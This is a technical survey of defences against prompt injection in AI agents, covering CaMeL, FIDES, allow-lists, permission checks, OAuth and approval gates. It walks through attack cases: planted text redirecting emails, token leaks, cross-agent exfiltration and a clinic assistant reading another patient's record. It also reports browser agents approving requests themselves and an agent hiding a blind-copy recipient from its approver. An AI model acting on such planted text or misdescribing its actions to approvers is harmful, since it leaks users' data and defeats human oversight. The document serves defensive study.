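The simplest design removes one part of the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out). Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. An agent that works unsupervised should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

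- It processes inputs that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than the one in Willison's trifecta, because it also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants the agent's actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

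The clinic's assistant could therefore read both medical histories and the documents patients upload, as long as John Doe approved each email before the assistant sent it.

An agent can also switch properties during a session if the order is safe. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens private records. Any planted text it had picked up would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

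Meta cautions that the rule does not protect against hallucinations or excessive access, and that a user may approve a harmful action without thinking. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users accept about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

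### Permitted destinations

An allow-list of destinations needs no human attention. The clinic's harness could block email to any address that isn't on a list of specialists' addresses. This check would not require analysing the message or the model's reason for choosing the recipient.

Rahman and Kim compared an allow-list with defences that depend on the model's judgement. Their test agent held a secret token, which it was allowed to send only to one trusted server, and had to summarise a web page containing an instruction to send the token elsewhere. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, resisted all ten basic kinds of attack. But when the researchers reworded the instruction so that sending the token looked like a routine technical step, 31.9% of attempts succeeded in one run and 40.0% in another with the same settings.

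The table shows how the defences did against the reworded attacks. SecAlign is a published method that trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text.

| Defence | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule to keep the token confidential | GPT-4o | 31.9% |
| Rule against passing on the token "in any form", with examples | GPT-4o | 0% |
| The same examples without "in any form" | GPT-4o | 48.8% |
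| None | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.2% |
| SecAlign | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% |
| Separate planner and reader | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% |
| Allow-list of destinations | Any, by design | 0% |

The ordinary confidentiality rule had little effect. When Rahman and Kim removed it, the success rate rose only to 38.1%, an increase within the variation between runs. The broad rule worked until they narrowed its wording, so a developer relying on it would depend on the model treating every new attack as covered. Small differences in the table mean little, because most rows come from a single run.

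The allow-list's 0% leak rate follows from the definitions, because the researchers counted a leak when the token went to an unapproved server, and the list blocks all such servers. A more informative comparison is with another of their defences, a filter that searched outgoing messages for the token. It failed when the model disguised the token in a form the filter could not decode, whereas an allow-list doesn't have to recognise the token.

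The test agent took only one step, so the experiment can't show what happens when an agent tries again after a refusal. Commercial products may also have more protection than the model alone. Rahman and Kim tried some of the reworded attacks on the ChatGPT website, where none of 48 valid attempts succeeded, but they could not tell which safeguard was responsible.

Allow-lists work best when an agent has few legitimate destinations. If John Doe wants his history sent to a specialist the clinic has never dealt with, the list would block that email too. Kim and colleagues point out a more general problem. Fetching a public web page is normally harmless, but it leaks data if the address contains confidential information. An allow-list must therefore either permit the site and risk a leak or block it and prevent harmless requests. To avoid this trade-off, the software has to track which data goes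 into each request.

### A planner and a reader

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent into two models, a planner and a reader. The planner can call tools but receives only the user's request, while the reader processes untrusted text but has no tools. The software stores the reader's answers under names such as `summary_1`, and the planner uses those names without receiving the contents.

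Rahman and Kim tested a simple version of this split. Their planner had no access to the web page and their reader had no access to the token, so text planted in the page could not reach a component that held the token. The agent still completed nine of ten ordinary tasks. However, this was an easy case because the agent took the same steps whatever the page contained.

The split protects the choice of steps but not the values that go into them. Suppose the user wants to email Bob, whose address is in a document. The planner requests the address from the reader, but planted text in the document makes the reader return a stranger's address instead. The planner then sends the planned email to that address.

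### CaMeL, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this gap in 2025 and designed CaMeL to close it. CaMeL keeps the planner and the reader and adds labels that record where each value came from and who may read it.

A user might ask an agent, "Send the meeting notes to Bob. His address is in the notes," when somebody has planted text in the notes to redirect the email to a stranger. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

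**1. The planner writes a program.** It sees the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes the whole plan in a restricted version of Python:

```python
notes = get_meeting_notes("latest")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Meeting notes", body=notes)
```

**2. An interpreter fetches the notes.** The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program line by line. It stores the notes and attaches two labels, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls "Sources" and "Readers".

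**3. The reader looks for the address.** Its output must have the form of an email address, so it can't pass along a paragraph of instructions. But the planted text may still cause it to return the stranger's address.

**4. The interpreter labels the answer.** The address came from the notes, so it inherits their labels:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| The subject line | The plan | Anyone |
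| `notes` | The notes file, which other people can edit | The user, Bob and Carol |
| `address` | The notes file, through the reader | The user, Bob and Carol |

**5. A policy checks the email before it goes out.** A policy is a short function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call. Here, it could require that every recipient already has permission to read the notes. The stranger does not, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it. If the reader had returned Bob's real address, the email would have gone out.

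A policy that allowed only recipients from trusted sources would block an email to the stranger, but it would also block one to Bob, because his real address came from the same untrusted notes. The user would then have to approve a legitimate email.

The planted text also cannot add a second email, because the planner finished the program before anyone opened the notes. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that untrusted data can affect which existing branch of a plan runs but cannot add a new one.

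CaMeL's policies run only when the program reaches a tool call, so an agent may do a lot of work before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it starts. It models every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes that path to the planner, which tries to fix the program. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs. CaMeL must still check rules that depend on actual values, such as a list of readers.

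### The cost of CaMeL

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an independent run of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). It completed the user's task in 31% of cases under attack.

Those results may understate CaMeL's performance, because they come from the developers of a competing system, who had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison. Their own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks, but some attacks on it succeeded, while none succeeded against CaMeL. A test of CaMeL and AttriGuard by He and colleagues found a much smaller loss of about 20%.

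CaMeL's policies provide much of its protection but also cause much of its loss of usefulness. In another set of runs, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded against one model with the policies switched off. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. The paper also reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness.

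### When one agent instructs another

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL does not make a group of agents safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator directed a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own copy. They planted text in the database and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack.

The database agent and the orchestrator correctly passed the text along without showing it to their planners. But the orchestrator then put the summary into a written instruction for the notification agent, whose planner treated the entire instruction as its user's request. That planner therefore wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

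The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The notification agent's planner would receive only "send this summary to Julie", while the summary would arrive as a labelled value that the planner can't read.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is low because most attacks in the test did not cross the boundary between agents, but the Slack example shows that an attack can. Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, though only slightly for the strongest models.

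### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a much older method for tracking data through a computer system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, Microsoft's version for agents. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

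`readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)`

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. The software permits a message only if every recipient is on both. The combined data counts as trusted only if both pieces were trusted.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates this with an email inbox. Priya sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, emailed Alex to ask about them. Alex tells an agent to answer the unanswered emails. The agent reads both emails, so only people with access to both may read what it writes: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The software therefore blocks a reply to Marco unless Alex approves it. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the reply could go out. Neither email contains injected text, so an injection filter would have found nothing.

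FIDES uses the labels in two main policies:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

For tools that send data, a developer can require each call to satisfy both policies or just one. If either is enough, a user can deliberately share a private file with somebody new, as long as the agent has read nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues assume that such sharing is intentional, but it isn't if the model invents the recipient's address, which can happen even when all the data in the conversation is trusted. Always requiring permitted flow would prevent data from being sent to an invented address, but it would also interrupt users whenever they share something on purpose.

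### Keeping the planner's context clean

A language model's output may depend on any part of its input, so the software has to treat the output as depending on all of it. Once an agent has read one untrusted email, the software treats every later action as untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks most of what the user wants the agent to do.

FIDES therefore hides untrusted data from the planner, as CaMeL does, but it also lets the planner open a hidden value if it needs to, and then restricts what the planner can do afterwards. Between these two options, the planner can send the reader a question with only a few possible answers. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any recent email asks for a meeting. The reader returns yes or no, and the planner continues with that answer. Planted text could change the answer, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction or a stranger's address.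 Costa and colleagues describe this option but did not use it in their main tests.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without protection, 152 injections succeeded. With the policies on, none succeeded after the researchers excluded three cases they judged AgentDojo had miscounted. The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
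|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Policies, but nothing hidden from the planner | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On a simple average of the four settings, FIDES lowered task completion from 84% to 50%. The agent that had the same policies but no hidden data averaged 42%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with values it couldn't see.

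The perfect security score needs some qualification because Costa and colleagues knew in advance where planted text could appear. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A clinic setting up its own labels would not have that information.

### Is the loss of usefulness a fair comparison?

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, acknowledge that designs like CaMeL and FIDES can reduce task completion by up to 30%. But they argue that such comparisons unfairly favour the unprotected agent, because benchmarks let it take important actions without asking a person, while many agents in practice have to ask before each one. A fairer test would count the approvals each agent needs.

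This is a good argument for products that do ask, such as coding assistants. It doesn't help a user whose protected agent fails at a task that an unprotected one would have finished.

Kolluri and colleagues also built an improved version of FIDES, called Prudentia, whose planner knows the policies and can plan around them. With no human approval, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. When approvals were allowed, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer, partly because it can ask the user to approve a whole document as trusted instead of approving each action. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. But if the user overlooks planted text in the email, the software would treat that text as trusted too.

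Kim and colleagues extended information-flow control to the command line, where software can't easily predict what a command will do. Their system, Flowsh, tracks which files and websites a command reads while it runs. It holds changes to files in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policies allow. It has to check web requests before sending them, because nobody can take back data that a server has received.

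On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a standard set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the attacker could dictate the model's output after the injection.

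Results on more open-ended work are less encouraging. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several kinds of defence on tasks that change as the agent works. An unprotected GPT-4o agent completed about half of the tasks under attack, and every defence built on GPT-4o sharply reduced that share.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A planner that can't see a document can't freely choose its steps based on what the document says. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks require the agent to choose its steps after reading something, but about 43% of the banking and chat tasks do. In some of these tasks, the choice depends on a yes-or-no question, as with the meeting request. In others, such as "read this file and do what it says", the steps depend entirely on the document.

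No label can make that last kind of task safe, because the user has asked the agent to obey untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a run in which CaMeL's planner completed such a task with the policies switched off. The planner wrote a program that read each instruction in the file and called whichever tool matched. This did what the user asked, but also let an attacker who could edit the file choose the tools, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

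Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found the same weakness using software that adapts its attacks based only on whether each earlier version worked. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user had left the choice of action to a document than when the user had named the action. A filter that had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones, while some designs that restrict an agent's actions held up. But these designs require a clear statement of what the user wants, and people often use agents to avoid giving one.

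### Writing the labels and policies

Somebody has to decide which data is trusted, who may read it and what each tool may do. Willison, who welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence against prompt injection, is nervous about any design that leaves users to set security policies, which even experts find hard to write.

The work also grows with the number of tools. Microsoft has built software that adds labels to existing tools, but for each tool a developer must describe its output, write a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and choose or write a policy. If a developer forgets a label, the protection can disappear without warning, because, as Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains, the software treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A clinic that forgot to label its document reader would have no protection against planted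 text in uploads.

Microsoft is considering a stricter default. General policies can save developers work, and Costa and colleagues needed only three for all of AgentDojo. Some tools already declare whether they only read data or reach outside systems, and software can derive cautious labels from those declarations.

### Trusted places that strangers can use

Attackers have sent data out through sites that vendors had approved. In one case, planted text made Claude Cowork upload files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own domain. Information-flow control can handle this better than an allow-list because its labels can describe who will be able to read the data rather than who owns the server.

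Microsoft gives an example from GitHub in which an attacker posts a request in a public project for information from a private one, and an agent with access to both posts the answer as a public comment. Both projects are on the same trusted site, so an allow-list of sites would permit the comment. With labels, the software records that the agent has read untrusted text and private data, and stops it from posting anywhere public. An agent that works only on public projects, or only on private ones, can continue without interruption.

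This works only if the software has an accurate list of readers. Microsoft's policy for its chat program Teams looks up a channel's current members before the agent posts there. In the Claude Cowork case, the software would have had to detect that the upload was going to a stranger's account, which the domain name alone did not show.

Data can also leak through the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that private data won't flow directly into something an outsider can read. An outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn a little. In Paul's test of Claude's web-fetching tool, the links Claude followed similarly revealed facts about the user. Preventing every such leak would mean banning nearly every action an outsider can see once the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

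### False content

Planted text can do harm without leaking any data. Suppose John Doe asks the clinic's assistant to summarise an uploaded letter and send the summary to his specialist. The letter contains hidden text that gets the model reading it to leave an allergy out of the summary. The assistant sends the summary to the right person and breaks no rule about who may read it, but the specialist receives a dangerously incomplete summary.

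Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the content of a message to be trusted. That would prevent the false summary, but it would also stop the assistant from sending a summary of any outside document.

Agents that control a screen have a similar problem, because they must rely on what the screen shows to decide where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL for these agents, using 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. An attacker still can't add steps to the plan, but a misleading screen can send a planned click to the wrong place. Having several models cross-check the screen raised token use to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent. The models still had trouble telling fake cookie notices from real ones, and an attack that altered an image's pixels got past them.

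### Products in 2026

Allow-lists are common in commercial agents, including Salesforce's Agentforce and Google's Antigravity. Full information-flow control is newer, and the clearest examples come from Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. By default, FIDES hides untrusted results from the main model and lets a separate model without tools process them. Developers can instead let the main model read the text and rely on the policies alone. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a planted bug report and then opens a file of passwords. FIDES allows this but blocks the public comment that would have revealed the file's contents. The policies are cautious, so once an untrusted report is in the agent's context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the report.

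GitHub's server for connecting agents to its projects can now label its results if developers turn the feature on. It labels public projects as untrusted and private ones as trusted, which can overstate how safe private projects are, since employees can copy outside text into them. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, can use these labels to check its tool calls. The check covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other company's server, and users have to turn it on. Copilot's version of the check and Agent Framework's are both still experimental.

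## Which permission checks work whatever caused the call?

The clinic's assistant can fetch patient 2's record because its tool never compares the number in the call with the patient who logged in. Quarkslab repaired this with a few lines in the tool and no change to the model. Slightly simplified, the repaired function looks like this:

```python
def get_patient_medical_history(patient_id):
    logged_in = session["user_id"]
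    if int(patient_id) != logged_in:
        return {"error": f"Refused. Your own number is {logged_in}."}
    return fetch_record(logged_in)
```

The web server sets the session's user number when John Doe logs in. The model can write any number in `patient_id`, but it can't change the session, so a call for patient 2 returns an error. Quarkslab gave the repaired assistant its fake diabetes study again, with the weaker of the two system prompts, and the tool rejected the call. Quarkslab didn't report a test with a number the model had invented, but the result would be the same, because the function doesn't receive any information about where the number came from.

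The error message reveals nothing about other patients, but it contains John Doe's own number, so a model that invented "2" can try again with "1".

Quarkslab also gives a shorter version in which the tool takes no arguments and reads the patient number from the session, so the model can't invent one. If a planted document contains a request for patient 2's record, the tool still returns John Doe's. The model might wrongly describe that record as patient 2's, but this wouldn't expose anyone's data.

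The shorter version wouldn't work for a doctor, who has to say which patient's record to open. The tool would need to look up whether the logged-in doctor treats that patient. This rule is more complicated, but it still depends only on the login and the clinic's own records.

### Rules in the database

A check inside one function protects only that function. If the clinic adds a tool for invoices, its developer has to remember to write the check again. Some agents also write their own database queries, which may not contain a patient number to compare.

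Many databases can apply the rule themselves, a feature called row-level security. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the clinic could turn the feature on for the table of medical histories and add this rule:

```sql
CREATE POLICY own_history ON medical_history
    FOR SELECT USING (patient_login = current_user);
```

If row-level security rules limit each user to their own rows and the harness connects to the database as John Doe, a query for every row in the table returns only his. The clinic must not connect through the account that owns the table, because PostgreSQL exempts the owner from these rules by default.

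A row-level rule hides forbidden rows without reporting an error. An agent that asks for patient 2 gets an empty result and may tell John Doe that patient 2 has no medical history, much as the Siemens assistant reported that a station had no failures. The clinic could avoid this by keeping the check in the tool, which returns a clear refusal, and using the database rule to catch whatever the tool misses.

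### Tokens that carry the user's rights

Agents often use other companies' services, where the developer can't add a rule to the database. The usual solution is OAuth, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. If the user agrees, an authorisation server gives the app a token, which the app sends with each request. The token can specify the user, the service it is for, the permitted kinds of access (called scopes) and when it expires.

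In its August 2026 post, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person the agent works for. The clinic's logs would then show that the assistant opened a record on John Doe's behalf.

NIST also recommends that credentials expire quickly, since many agents exist only for one task. Anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it until it expires. A newer method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, makes the sender prove that it also holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

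Scopes are often too broad. For example, a scope that permits reading medical records doesn't limit whose records can be read. NIST points to an extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets an app request more specific access, such as access to one patient's test results. Another proposal, Transaction Tokens, passes the details of a request from one agent to the next, which helps ensure that each agent has no more access than the one that delegated work to it.

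Even narrow permissions limit an agent's access only as well as the rest of the system allows. NIST warns that agents may find leftover credentials and use them to gain more access.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, whose current version dates from 28 July 2026. Its *Authorization* specification (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept requests from anyone who can reach it. The detailed rules cover servers that agents contact over the web. A server on the user's own computer should instead take its credentials from that computer's settings.

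The table combines the main rules for servers that support authorisation with advice from the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) and its *Security Best Practices*.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| An agent's software names the server it wants a token for | Required |
| A server rejects tokens issued for other services | Required |
| A server never forwards the token it received to another service | Required |
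| An agent's software requests only the scopes it needs | Recommended |
| Tokens expire quickly | Recommended |
| An agent starts with low-risk access, such as reading, and requests more when it needs it | Recommended |

The ban on forwarding tokens addresses a form of the confused deputy problem. If a server passed on a user's token, the next service might treat it as already checked by the server. The server must instead get a separate token for that service. OWASP also advises against forwarding in its February 2026 guide for developers of these servers.

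Many developers still omit the first two required rules in the table, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software.

The clinic could follow every rule in the table and still leak patient 2's record. John Doe's token would be genuine, issued for the clinic's server and valid for reading records. The protocol requires servers to keep data from unauthorised parties, but the clinic has to write the check that does this. *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without such a check as a common mistake.

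The same guide applies the clinic's fix to saved work, such as a shopping basket. A server gives the agent an identifier for the basket, which the agent sends back as an ordinary argument, so a model could invent an identifier or copy another user's. The guide recommends storing each basket under both its own identifier and the user's, and taking the user's identifier from the verified token. It also recommends making basket identifiers random, but a server must not treat knowing one as proof of identity.

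Two of the protocol's defaults work against narrow access. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the agent's software requests all the scopes the server lists. The list is meant to be minimal, but some developers include every scope. When an agent needs more access, its software requests the new scopes together with the old ones, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. A long-running agent can therefore accumulate access unless somebody revokes it.

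### Official guidance

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises against this kind of accumulation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the centre's May 2026 guidance recommends giving agents the minimum access they need for the shortest time. The centre considers an agent not ready for use if its operator can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

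In August, the NCSC added that each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials limited to its task, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. The NCSC also told organisations to include every key, token and logged-in session an agent can reach when they assess the damage it could do.

The NCSC also contributed to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote. The paper describes a calendar agent that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. It also warns against checking permissions only once, when the agent starts. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support agent and can manage customers' accounts because the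 agent still relies on its earlier permissions. A check on every call, like the clinic's, would use current permissions.

The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which is a stricter limit than most developers would like. The clinic's assistant would exceed that limit even after the repair, and so would commercial agents that read a company's email.

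Some of the guidance is unfinished. According to Booth and colleagues, NIST asked in its February draft whether permissions could change automatically when an agent gains new tools. The August post mostly recommends existing standards and acknowledges that they need to develop further.

### Data the user may see

These checks don't stop an agent from sending out data that its user is entitled to see. If a planted document makes John Doe's assistant email his history to a stranger, the tool returns the record because he is allowed to read it. The database rule and the token permit the request too. EchoLeak, the Copilot Cowork test and the thefts in OMNI-LEAK all relied on a user's legitimate access.

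OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

Narrow permissions still limit the data an agent can leak. An agent that can open only this week's calendar can't leak the contract archive. Read-only access prevents an agent from sending email, but it can leak data by opening a web page, as the Grok and Claude cases showed.

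David C of the NCSC favours a stricter rule that came from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the assistant read a stranger's document, it would lose access to John Doe's history, so an attacker would have nothing to steal. But the assistant would also be unable to compare the document with his history, and he may have uploaded it for that comparison. Information-flow control can be less restrictive, because it can let the assistant read both and block only the email.

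### What a person approves

Many products ask a person for approval before an agent sends, pays or deletes something. The six agencies want this to continue for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Approval works for the email to a stranger, since John Doe can recognise his specialist's address. It can't replace the clinic's check, because he has no right to approve access to patient 2's record. He may not know his own patient number, so a request to open patient 2's record might look normal to him.

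*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a useful approval. An attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and it must cover exactly the action the software then carries out. The second condition resembles a European rule for online payments, under which a confirmation code works only for the amount and payee shown to the customer.

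Agents can fail the first condition without a sophisticated attack. *The Agent Clicks Approve* found that browser agents approved access requests themselves. When the service checked each request against what the user's task named, it rejected all 70 unauthorised requests and still accepted those the user had asked for. An approval typed into the chat is also weak, because a model can invent the user's "yes".

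Kodathala and colleagues checked the second condition in ten toolkits for building agents. They could measure it for eight approval mechanisms. Three carried out exactly what the person had approved, one did so partly, and in the other four, something could change the action after approval. They didn't test the popular coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

People can also approve the wrong action when the request they see doesn't describe it accurately. In a test of the Model Context Protocol's form for asking users questions, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests. The form passes on whatever text the server writes. Under the protocol, developers are already supposed to use a different method for sensitive requests.

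### A card built from the call

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up, which puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway runs on a separate computer that the agent can't control. For an email, it works like this:

1. The agent sends the gateway its tool call. The gateway stores the call in a standard form, with every argument and recipient.
2. A fixed policy allows the call, refuses it or requires approval.
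3. If the call needs approval, the gateway shows a card on the user's phone. Ordinary code writes the card from the stored call. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. The user approves with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the phone. The phone signs a value computed from the stored call, and any change to the call would change that value.
5. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent submits different arguments, the gateway refuses them.

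In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and leaves this out of its description. Some products already use a language model as the approver, so the researchers showed the request to 15 current models. All of them approved it when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown a card that listed both recipients.

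The table gives the main results. For the first two rows, the researchers inserted attackers' actions into AgentDojo's user tasks, making 609 combinations. The agent described each attacker's action as the one the user wanted.

| Measure | Agent's description | Card built from the call |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, simulated person who compares the request with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Successful attacks, simulated person who believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% |
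| Attacks that the 15 models refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the 15 models refused | 0% | 16% |

The remaining 3% were actions that the policy allowed without asking. The second row shows that a better card doesn't help someone who reads only the agent's explanation. When the researchers removed the explanation, the rate for that simulated person fell from 54% to 5%.

The 16% refusal rate probably overstates the card's downside. Most of these refusals mentioned placeholder text the researchers had used as the body of a message. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

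Approval on the phone worked no measurably better than a card on the agent's own computer, except in a few cases where only the phone version let the user approve similar actions in advance. But the researchers never tested an attack that took over that computer's display, and protecting against such an attack is the main reason to use a separate device. The phone's signature also lets other people verify the approval later.

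The researchers proved mathematically that the gateway runs only what the user approved. The proof assumes that the user decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation, that only the user can register the phone, and that the page shows the card accurately. The last assumption matters because the phone doesn't display the value it signs.

No people took part in these experiments. The 3% in the first row is a best case because the simulated person compares every detail perfectly, which no real user does. The test of language models used only 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, all written by the researchers.

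### Too many requests

People who get many approval requests stop reading them. NIST compares this to an attack on logins in which a thief who has a password sends approval prompts to the owner's phone until the owner taps "allow". An agent that asks for approval at every step can have the same effect without an attacker.

Kodathala and colleagues could test seven toolkits for a limit on the number of requests in a single run, and none had one. Agent Step-Up allows one pending card per session and locks out an agent after three refusals. In a simulation, flooding the user with requests succeeded every time without such limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them. The limits give an attacker fewer chances, but the user can still make a mistake on any of them.

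The researchers also simulated a person who becomes more likely to approve with each request. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never required approval, 35% when it required approval for everything, and 31% when it required approval only for amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under this last policy used actions that no longer needed approval. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire, and other assumptions changed which policy did best.

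Letting users approve similar actions in advance reduces the number of requests, but it can make a careless approval more harmful. In one scenario, an attacker tried to reuse an approval for a different recipient. For a simulated user who approved 30% of requests without reading them, advance approval raised the attacker's success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless tap also approved later actions.
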